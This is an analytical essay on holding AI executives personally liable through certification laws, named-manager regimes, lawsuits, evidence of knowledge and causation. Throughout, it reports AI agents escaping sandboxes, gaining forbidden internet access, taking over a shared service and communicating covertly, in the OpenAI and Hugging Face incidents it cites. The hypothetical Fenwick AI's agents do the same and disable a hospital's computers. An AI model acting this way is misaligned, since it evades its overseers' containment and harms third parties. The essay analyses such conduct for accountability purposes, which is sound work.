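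Penalties on companies have been easier to agree on. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order to shut down an AI system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

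### What California and New York already require

SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.0001% of the value of a company worth $850 billion.

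Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, though employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. The company pays even if the chief executive personally made the false statement. The duty to report critical incidents covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would have to qualify another way, for example as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

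New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private individuals can't sue under the act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance but set no penalty for those staff.

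California came closer to naming an executive in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, removed the criminal penalty after the industry objected. The final text still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it would give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*.

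### Sarbanes-Oxley and Richard Scrushy

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-known American law that requires executives to certify their companies' reports. In every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

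Requiring a signature is useful even before anyone commits a crime. A chief executive who must vouch for controls across a large company asks division heads to vouch for theirs, and they ask their own staff to do the same. The executive can no longer claim that financial reporting was someone else's job, but can still claim that the staff lied.

In 2003 Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, became the first chief executive charged with falsely certifying financial reports, over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' derivative suit found that he had taken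 part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The lower civil standard of proof made it possible to hold him responsible. In the criminal case, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, even though he had signed the certification.

Convictions for false certification have been rare, and they usually come with ordinary fraud charges. Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to false certification and received 27 months in prison for his part in the company's fraud. After the 2008 financial crisis, prosecutors did not charge the chief executive of any large American bank with the offence. The SEC alleges false certification more often, usually as an extra count in civil accounting cases.

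Another part of the Act makes it easier to recover money from chief executives. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive return bonuses and share profits from the 12 months after the faulty accounts were first published, even if he or she did nothing wrong. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million after the SEC sued him without alleging that he took part in the company's fraud. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator take back a year's bonus when a lab's safety report proved false, without a trial over what the chief executive knew or intended.

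### Named managers in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime holds executives accountable for how they manage as well as for what they sign. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, which began in March 2016, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that every important area is assigned to someone.

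If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A separate crime covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, but no banker is known to have been charged with it.

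In its first decade the regime produced only a handful of penalties. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. They later banned him from senior posts for approving a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

The case of Carlos Abarca is more relevant to AI. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customer accounts to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many people out of them. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances without properly checking that the supplier was ready. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines. The regulator had to show only that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to manage the supplier, not that he foresaw the failure or lied about it. The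 head of safety at an AI lab who accepts an untested assurance that a sandbox will contain a model could be in the same position.

The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave better or that regulators find cases difficult. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of respondents said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were from the industry it regulates.

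### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 goes further by making managers criminally liable for some of their companies' failures. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a social media or search company and require it to name a senior manager who can ensure the answer is accurate. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer properly, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule for AI labs could cover a demand for every report of an agent escaping.

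In January 2023, Conservative backbenchers forced ministers to add tougher liability for senior managers to the UK's Online Safety Bill. Under the final Act, Ofcom first decides that a company is breaching a child-safety duty and orders specific changes. Defying that order without a reasonable excuse can be a crime, and an officer is also guilty if the offence resulted from his or her consent, connivance or neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Ofcom has fined several companies under the Act, but no senior manager is publicly known to have been convicted.

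If managers face prison only after disobeying an order, they know exactly what the law requires before they risk punishment. The first failure also goes unpunished, which may be acceptable for a badly designed website but is less acceptable for a lab whose first failure could be very large.

Suppose a legislature had applied these legal models to Fenwick AI, the imaginary lab whose agents escaped in January, March and May and disabled a hospital's computers in June. Safety staff told the lab's chief executive, Priya Nair, about each escape.

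| Model | What the law would have required | Nair's position after June |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Nair signs a report in April listing every escape so far | Guilty if she knowingly left out January or March |
| Senior Managers Regime | Written statements make the head of safety responsible for containment and Nair for the whole company | The regulator asks whether each took reasonable steps after the warnings |
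| Online Safety Act | In April a regulator orders Fenwick to repair its sandbox | Guilty if Fenwick defied the order because of her consent or neglect |

None of these cases would require prosecutors to prove that Nair wanted an agent to attack a hospital. In the first case, however, she could avoid guilt by reporting every escape honestly and continuing the tests.

### An investor's argument for personal liability

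Giorgos Tsetis, co-founder of the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and an investor in Anthropic and xAI, wants AI executives to face the kind of responsibility he had. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, his commentary in Fortune on 17 October (Tsetis, 2026), argues that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing themselves. He calls a fine on the company "just another line item". He would penalise leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

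His investments give him reasons both to oppose and to support personal liability. It could slow the companies he partly owns, but he thinks it would win them customers' trust, as he believes it did for Nutrafol.

The Raines, Florida and Texas have all sued Altman, so Tsetis overstates the gap in the law when he writes that decisions contributing to suicides or cyberattacks carry no personal legal jeopardy. It would be more accurate to say that nobody knows whether such suits will work. He is also too confident that an executive who misstates revenue can be held personally responsible. Scrushy's acquittal, despite a signed certificate and guilty pleas from five finance chiefs, shows how hard that can be.

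His most persuasive point is that personal exposure makes managers worry about what a safety checklist leaves out and ensure that problems reach them early. The chain of signatures under Sarbanes-Oxley works in a similar way, and the fine on Abarca shows why a manager would want to check what a supplier says. OpenAI's leaders might have learned of the agents' communication in June if one of them had been personally responsible for containment. But if the law punished only leaders who knew about a problem, they might have preferred not to find out.

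The supplement industry is weaker evidence than Tsetis suggests. The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies there, yet Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated in 2015 that supplements caused about 23,000 emergency hospital visits a year in the United States. There might have been more visits without personal liability, but one successful founder's experience isn't enough to establish that.

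### Empty signatures and scapegoats

Critics expect a safety certificate to become a routine form that lawyers prepare and executives sign. In 2002 the SEC ordered the leaders of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts, and studies of these first financial certifications reached different results. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that investors did not react, which suggests the certifications gave them no new information. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that shares in bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts unusually hard to check.

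A more basic weakness of an AI certificate is that nobody agrees on what would make a frontier model safe, whereas accounting has detailed rules and an established profession of auditors. A chief executive could sign "our safeguards are reasonable" in good faith and be badly wrong. Narrow factual statements would be harder to sign without checking. The certificate could list every occasion in the past quarter when an agent left its test environment, or state that the safety team finished its tests before release. Outside auditors could compare these statements with the company's logs. In September Newsom signed bills to create a pathway for audits of the top AI companies and a registry of auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times.

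The other danger is that a company will appoint someone to take the blame. Regulators fined Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, but not its chief executive. Abarca had run the part of the business that failed, and the evidence may simply have pointed to him. A frontier lab could give its head of safety the legal duty to contain AI agents while the chief executive kept control of the budget and the launch date. The head of safety would then risk a fine or prison for the chief executive's decisions.

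Legislatures can make this harder by choosing the post themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley specifies who must sign, and British regulators can refuse a bank's candidate. An AI law could require the chief executive to sign, and could also give the person responsible for containment the power to stop any test without permission. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. Under such a law, one named person would have had to make that decision and record the reasons.

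## What must be proved about one person's role and knowledge

No American law yet requires AI companies to record who approved a dangerous test, so anyone who sues or prosecutes an executive has to reconstruct the decision. Supporters of personal liability expect emails, minutes and witnesses to make this possible. Supporters of enterprise liability doubt it, because many people contribute to each decision at a frontier lab, and perhaps nobody knew enough to be at fault. The few rulings on technology executives so far give some support to both views.

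### Why the claims against Mark Zuckerberg failed

The closest rulings come from lawsuits over social media. Hundreds of plaintiffs are suing Meta, Google, TikTok's owner and Snap in federal court in California, alleging that the companies designed their platforms to hook children. In 25 of those cases, the plaintiffs also sued Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. They accused him of fraudulently or carelessly concealing the platforms' dangers while he told Congress and the public that Meta kept people safe. They said he controlled the platforms' design but did not sue him for designing a harmful product.

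Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over *Musk v. Altman*, dismissed the claims in April 2024 and gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024). The plaintiffs had told her that their case rested entirely on Zuckerberg's omissions, and an omission is a misrepresentation only if the speaker had a duty to disclose the missing facts. They argued that he had this duty because he knew far more than the public, he had told part of the truth, and people trusted him as "Silicon Valley's approximation of a philosopher king".

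Gonzalez Rogers found no support for these arguments in the law of any of the 13 states involved. A duty to disclose usually arises between people who do business together or have a relationship of trust. These plaintiffs had used Zuckerberg's platforms and perhaps heard him on a broadcast, but none had dealt with him. She thought a duty based on fame would apply to anyone the public recognised.

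The judge let the plaintiffs try again under the personal participation rule, by showing that Zuckerberg had taken part in Meta's concealment. According to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*, they alleged that he knew of research from 2018 that linked Facebook use among girls aged 10 to 12 to dieting and worries about their bodies. They also alleged that he had turned down requests for child safety resources and, in 2020, had stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts favoured the ban.

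Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Zuckerberg was one of the many chief executives who are "hands off". But on 7 November 2024 she dismissed the claims again, writing that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient". The plaintiffs had to show that he directed, authorised or took part in the concealment. Products Liability Law Reporter's *Court dismisses several direct claims against Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) gives her example of a missing allegation, that he told an employee to suppress an internal report Meta was going to disclose.

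This ruling is narrower than it seems. Zuckerberg himself allegedly decided to stop the ban on filters, but that did not help the plaintiffs, because the decision was about a product and they were suing over hidden information. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether Zuckerberg could be liable for negligence over the filters. Adam Raine's parents and Florida support their negligence claims by alleging that Altman cut short the testing of GPT-4o. Florida's complaint is more vulnerable to the rulings where it alleges only that Altman "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the company's unlawful behaviour.

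The rulings also leave room for consumer-protection claims. ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024) argues that Zuckerberg's victory should make it harder for the Federal Trade Commission to pursue executives, and calls the two legal standards very similar. But the commission can get an injunction against someone who merely had authority to control a deception, whereas Gonzalez Rogers held that control was not enough under the state laws before her. Texas was one of the 13 states, but the plaintiffs sued for common-law misrepresentation, so she did not consider the consumer statute that Texas is now using against Altman.

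New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta is a practical argument for suing only the company. Judge Biedscheid removed Zuckerberg from the case in May 2024 but said later evidence might change his mind, according to Fortune (2024). The state later won $375 million from Meta without him as a defendant.

### Character.AI's founders

Founders of a small company leave clearer evidence of what they did. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the founders "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the underlying model. According to her complaint, they had left Google after it refused to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. They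 returned to Google in August 2024 under a $2.7 billion licensing deal that, she said, left Character.AI "a shell of a company".

These allegations are far more detailed than those against Zuckerberg, but no court decided whether they made the founders liable. Neither man lived in Florida, and Garcia conceded that the court had no direct jurisdiction over them under Florida's jurisdiction statute or the Constitution. She argued that they were the company's alter egos, so its presence in Florida counted as theirs. She was using veil-piercing to establish jurisdiction. In Florida, a plaintiff must show that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this use caused the injury.

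In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" the alter-ego theory. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could renew their objection. The founders had also argued that Garcia did not allege they took part in any negligence. Conway answered in a footnote that the court's jurisdiction over them, if it existed, would depend on attributing the company's acts to them. An alter-ego finding would therefore bring the owners into court and make their personal participation less important.

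Conway had only postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, although Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project wrote that the founders' personal involvement gave it jurisdiction. The founders renewed their objection that August, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). They had raised the same objection in a Texas case, where two families also replied that the founders were the company's alter egos (Mealey's' *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit* (2025)).

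In January 2026, the parties settled Garcia's case. The court dismissed it and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the agreement covered both founders and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available, so it is unclear whether either founder paid anything personally.

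### Suing a Californian in another state

A court can hear any claim against a person who lives in its state. If the defendant lives elsewhere, the claim must normally arise from something they did in the state or aimed at it. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones bring a libel suit in California against a writer and an editor who worked in Florida, because their article was about her life and career in California. But in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), it held that two travellers could not bring a suit in Nevada against a police officer who had seized their cash at an airport in Georgia, even though they felt the loss in Nevada.

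Altman's position falls between those cases. He knew that Floridians would use ChatGPT, but OpenAI released the same product almost everywhere. Florida alleges that he approved conduct that was "delivered to and/or affected Florida", but the complaint's paragraph on jurisdiction over him identifies no decision specifically about Florida. Jurisdiction over OpenAI is easier to establish because it sells subscriptions there. The alter-ego theory that Garcia used would be a poor substitute against Altman, who told senators in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. Even if he has acquired some since, OpenAI has large outside investors and a board.

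Private plaintiffs can avoid the problem by suing in California, as Adam Raine's parents did. A state attorney general can't do so as easily, because state courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties owed to other states. Investors hardly face the problem. Federal securities law lets them serve a defendant anywhere in the country, and under Delaware law anyone who becomes a director or senior officer of a Delaware corporation consents to being sued there for breaching their duties to it. The same chief executive might therefore avoid a jury trial in Florida but still have to defend a suit by OpenAI's shareholders in Delaware.

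### What executives' warnings of catastrophe prove

AI executives have said more in public about the dangers of their products than leaders in most other industries. In November 2026, Platkin LLP collected many of these warnings in its complaint against five AI developers. The complaint quotes Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg as evidence of what their companies know. In a suit against an individual, a court will generally admit the defendant's own past statements, but someone else's warning matters only if the defendant heard it or shared the view. For example, the complaint cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The paper is evidence of its authors' views, which the head of Google DeepMind may not have shared.

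Several of the quotations are also less useful in context:

- Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post dated 25 February 2015. OpenAI announced its founding that December.
- The complaint says Altman prepares for survival because AI might attack people. In the 2016 *New Yorker* profile that it cites, he also mentioned a lethal synthetic virus and nuclear war.
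- Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at about 25% in September 2025. The complaint says that this threat includes a biological attack, but its source for that is a report from July 2023.
- Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014, more than eight years before he founded xAI.

An old warning can still be useful evidence of what a person knew, though how useful depends on the legal claim. Someone who thought in 2015 that AI might end the world can hardly say in 2026 that he never considered the danger.

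| Claim | What the plaintiff or prosecutor must prove about the executive's mind | What a public warning of catastrophe contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable person would have foreseen this general kind of harm | Real help if agents escape and injure someone; little if a chatbot encourages a suicide |
| Reckless endangerment | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk | Evidence of awareness, but not of the risk in a particular test |
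| Fraudulent concealment | Knowledge of a fact that the executive had a duty to disclose | Usually helps the defence |
| Securities fraud | Intent to deceive, or severe recklessness about the truth | Helps the defence, unless the executive told investors something different |
| Breach of the duty of oversight | Knowing failure to monitor a central risk or respond to warning signs | Evidence that the risk was central, but not that reports reached the executive |
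| Federal computer intrusion | Intent to gain unauthorised access | Almost nothing |

Public warnings weaken a claim that an executive hid the danger. They can also weaken a failure-to-warn claim, because a user who already knows a product's risks can't blame the harm on the lack of a warning. But Altman could not rely on his 2015 remarks about the end of the world to answer the Raines, because parents would not learn from them that a chatbot may discuss suicide with their child.

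Garcia had better evidence of foresight, because Google employees had raised concerns about nearly the same harm she alleged. They were concerned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text a chatbot produces, and she alleged that her son came to believe a chatbot character was real. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants knew about the risks, released the product anyway and could control it.

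### From a general fear to a known defect

To be reckless, an executive must have been aware of the particular risk he or she ran. If Dana Reyes, the trucking executive, had told a conference that trucks kill thousands of people a year, nobody could infer that she knew her own truck's brakes were failing. The mechanic's warning proves that she knew, and a recklessness case requires evidence closer to that warning.

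A general estimate of AI risk is of little use in judging one decision. Suppose Priya Nair, Fenwick AI's chief executive, says publicly that there is a 25% chance of AI killing everyone. If that risk were spread evenly over 5,000 training runs and tests across the industry, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 17,000. Nair's lawyers would say that this is far too small to make one test reckless. A prosecutor would reply that a 1 in 17,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 460,000 deaths on average, which is substantial by any standard. In reality, the risk would vary between runs and tests, so both sides would need evidence about the test itself.

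The two sides would also argue over whether the risk was justified. An executive who thinks AI may be disastrous can still believe the world is safer if a careful company leads the technology's development. A jury might find that this belief made building the model reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip a containment check that its competitors could also afford.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how an executive's knowledge of the risks can become more specific. An executive who had only warned about AI in general would be in a far better position than one who approved the restart on 7 July despite knowing about the forbidden internet access in May and the takeover of a shared service discovered on 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant.

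Courts can sometimes treat a company as knowing more than any one of its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors convict the bank by adding together what different staff knew about a customer's cash withdrawals. Other courts have resisted this approach in fraud cases. A prosecutor can't combine employees' knowledge to convict an individual. If one OpenAI engineer knew about the message board and another knew about the internet access, a court might treat the company as knowing both facts, but Altman would know neither unless someone told him.

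### Preserving and demanding records

Evidence of what someone told an executive is easy to lose, particularly if it is in a chat. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman directing OpenAI to keep all material relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). After such a letter, neither he nor OpenAI could plausibly deny expecting litigation.

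If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that it was damaging to that party. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), which Google lost, the judge told jurors they could infer that chats the company had failed to keep would have hurt its case. But an inference about a company's missing chats is weak evidence of what one executive knew, unless that executive deleted them.

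California's subpoenas have so far produced little of use against an individual, by the state's account. The state describes the redacted messages that OpenAI supplied as "external communications" that covered selected incidents only at a high level (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling. If the state is right, it has not yet seen the internal messages that would show who approved the tests. Its lawsuit should help, because a judge supervises discovery and can order a party to hand over documents or punish it for refusing.

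Shareholders of a Delaware company have a separate route to records, though since 2025 it has mainly covered minutes and other formal board materials. They must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". To get anything else, such as an email from a head of safety, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential to their purpose. If the company doesn't have the required minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent, so a board that keeps no minutes about escaped agents could have to hand over emails.

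### Greg Brockman's diary

The best-known private record in AI litigation so far is the journal that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept in the company's early years. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, obtained it for the trial in spring 2026 and questioned Brockman about an entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The jury decided the case on the time limit for suing, so it did not have to decide what the journal proved.

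Diaries are valuable evidence because people write them as events happen, usually without a lawyer. But a court admits a person's words more readily against that person than against a colleague. Brockman's diary is strong evidence of what he thought in 2017, and a plaintiff can often use his statements about his work against OpenAI too. To use the diary against Altman, the plaintiff would need another reason for the court to admit it, such as an entry recording Altman's own words.

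Once evidence comes out at a public trial, other plaintiffs can use it. Two weeks after the verdict, Florida quoted Brockman's diary in its own complaint, including the line "we've been thinking that maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". But Brockman wrote "we", and the complaint attributes the plan to "executives at OpenAI", which doesn't prove which of them wanted it.

### Questioning a chief executive

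Companies often object when plaintiffs want to question their chief executive under oath. Many American courts apply the apex doctrine, which protects senior executives from harassment. These courts ask whether the executive has unique first-hand knowledge of the dispute and whether the plaintiffs could get the same information from someone else.

Zuckerberg has had less success resisting discovery than defending himself against claims. In a case about Meta's collection of patients' data, the plaintiffs asked to question him, and Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi found that he probably had some unique knowledge as a decision maker on privacy (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re March 14, 2025 Discovery Dispute re Zuckerberg Deposition*, 2025). According to an account posted by Cohen Milstein, she later stood by that finding and noted that neither of the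 executives Meta offered instead claimed to have made the final decision. In a lawsuit by authors over AI training, another judge ordered Meta to search Zuckerberg's files too (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Discovery Order*).

In October 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ordered Zuckerberg to testify at the first California state trial over social media addiction. She rejected the companies' apex doctrine argument and ruled that what their leaders knew and failed to do would be relevant to negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Spiegel Must Testify at Social Media Addiction Trial* (2025). A plaintiff can therefore use a chief executive's knowledge to prove the company's negligence without suing the chief executive.

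An AI executive who personally decides when to release models or restart tests will find it hard to avoid a deposition by arguing that a subordinate knows just as much. Plaintiffs need only show that the executive probably knows something useful. The same decisions would also support a claim for damages against the executive, but to win it plaintiffs must prove what he or she did.

### Lawyers and former employees

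A company can refuse to hand over confidential communications in which it sought or received legal advice. This privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If Nair emailed Fenwick's lawyer that three agents had escaped, a plaintiff could not demand the email, but could ask Nair under oath whether any agents had escaped and when she found out. The privilege belongs to the company, so a later board could give it up against Nair's wishes.

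Companies sometimes have lawyers commission an investigation after an incident, hoping that the privilege or a related rule will protect the findings. Capital One's lawyers had a security firm report on a 2019 breach in which a hacker took data on about 100 million people. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. An AI lab would probably have to investigate an escaped agent whether or not anyone sued, so a plaintiff could make the same argument to obtain the lab's report.

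Executives who defend themselves by saying that lawyers approved a decision usually have to disclose the advice. This could matter to Altman, who allegedly cited legal advice when he said that a model needed no safety review. But if the attorney-client privilege over that advice belongs to OpenAI, he could not waive it alone.

Former employees can supply evidence that is missing from documents, but confidentiality agreements may keep them from speaking before a lawsuit begins. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and OpenAI released former staff from the promises. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI power over that equity. Knowledge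 is hard to prove even with such documents, because a signature shows that someone approved a document but not that they read every clause.

A private agreement can't excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, and federal rules bar companies from obstructing staff who want to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither protection helps a bereaved family's lawyer who wants an informal conversation with a former safety researcher before filing a complaint. The lawyer needs the conversation most at this stage, because the complaint must describe the executive's role well enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

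California's SB 53 may produce better evidence from inside AI companies of what their leaders knew. It protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers able to deal with it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. An executive who received such a report could not easily deny knowing about the danger, but obtaining the report from the company would still take a lawsuit or an investigation.

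### What outside audits could add

Audits may soon create another record. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

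An audit would help a plaintiff most if it produced a dated letter to the chief executive about a specific weakness, such as a sandbox that agents could escape. If the executive then approved a test without fixing the weakness, the letter would be far better evidence of recklessness than any public remark about extinction. Financial auditors usually require managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed known problems. AI auditors could likewise ask a chief executive to sign a list of every known escape.

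Proving what a leader knew can depend on who is able to see the auditors' work. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an independent auditor's working papers from the tax authorities, partly because such auditors serve the public as well as their clients. A lab that hired its AI auditors through its lawyers could try to claim privilege. If the new standards required auditors to send serious findings to the chief executive and the board, and required companies to keep those findings, a court could later establish when each person learned of a danger.

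## Whether the harm can be traced to an executive's decision

Suppose an auditor's letter proves that Fenwick AI's chief executive, Priya Nair, knew about a dangerous flaw and released a model anyway. She would still owe an injured person nothing unless the release caused the injury. The plaintiff would have to show that the model's behaviour caused the harm, as in a case against Fenwick, and also that Nair's decision led to that behaviour. The second link is often the weaker one.

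### Factual cause and legal cause

A decision is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The order given by Dana Reyes, the trucking executive, meets this test because the cyclist would not have been hurt if the truck had stayed in the depot. Legal cause, often called proximate cause, requires the injury to come from the kind of danger that made the decision wrong. If the brakes had held but a falling tree had knocked the truck into the cyclist, Reyes's order would still be a factual cause but not a legal one. The order was wrong because the brakes might fail, and brake failure would not have caused that injury.

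California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Judges usually instruct them that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Suppose Nair cuts a model's testing from three months to a week, and the model encourages a user who then attacks a stranger. The stranger must show that longer testing would have found the flaw, that Fenwick would have fixed it, that the fixed model would have answered differently, and that the user would then not have attacked. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. Judges don't ask jurors to multiply probabilities, but Nair's lawyers could make the same point without numbers.

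### A risk that rises from 1.0% to 1.5%

Suppose 1.0% of a group of troubled people would commit an attack without the model, and 1.5% would with it. If 10,000 such people used the model, there would be 150 attacks, of which 100 would have happened anyway. The probability that the model caused any particular attack is therefore 50/150, or 33%. A civil plaintiff must show a probability above 50%, so all 150 victims would lose on this evidence, even though the model caused 50 of the attacks.

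To win on statistics alone, the victims would have to show that the model more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court used this arithmetic in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The 33% figure is correct only if the model never prevents an attack. If it prevented 20 attacks and caused 70 others, the total would still be 150, but the probability that it caused any given attack would rise to 47%.

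Some states let patients recover part of their damages when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of survival. Each victim would recover a third of their losses under that approach. But courts have mostly confined it to medicine, and a California appeals court rejected it even for medical cases in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

Chat logs can greatly change the probability that the model caused the attack. The starting figure of 33% equals odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the logs show that the model first proposed the attack and supplied a step the user couldn't work out, and such conversations are six times as common in attacks the model caused as in others. The odds then become 6 to 2, or 75%. If the logs instead show that the user arrived with a weapon, a date and a plan, and that pattern is four times as common in attacks that would have happened anyway, the odds become 1 to 8, or 11%.

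It is much harder to tell from logs what Nair's decision changed. Suppose three months of testing would have prevented half the attacks the model caused.

| Evidence | Chance that the model caused the attack | Chance that Nair's shorter testing caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone | 33% | 17% |
| Logs in which the model proposed the attack | 75% | 38% |
| Logs in which the user arrived with a plan | 11% | 6% |

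In the middle row, the victim could win a product liability case against Fenwick but lose a negligence case against Nair. To win against Nair too, the victim would need evidence from inside the company, such as a tester's note that one more week of testing would have exposed the flaw.

Adam Raine's parents rely on their son's chat logs. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The order of the messages may matter more than the totals, because a chatbot that brings up a method of suicide before the user does has done more to cause a death than one that repeats what the user has already said.

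### A user's suicide

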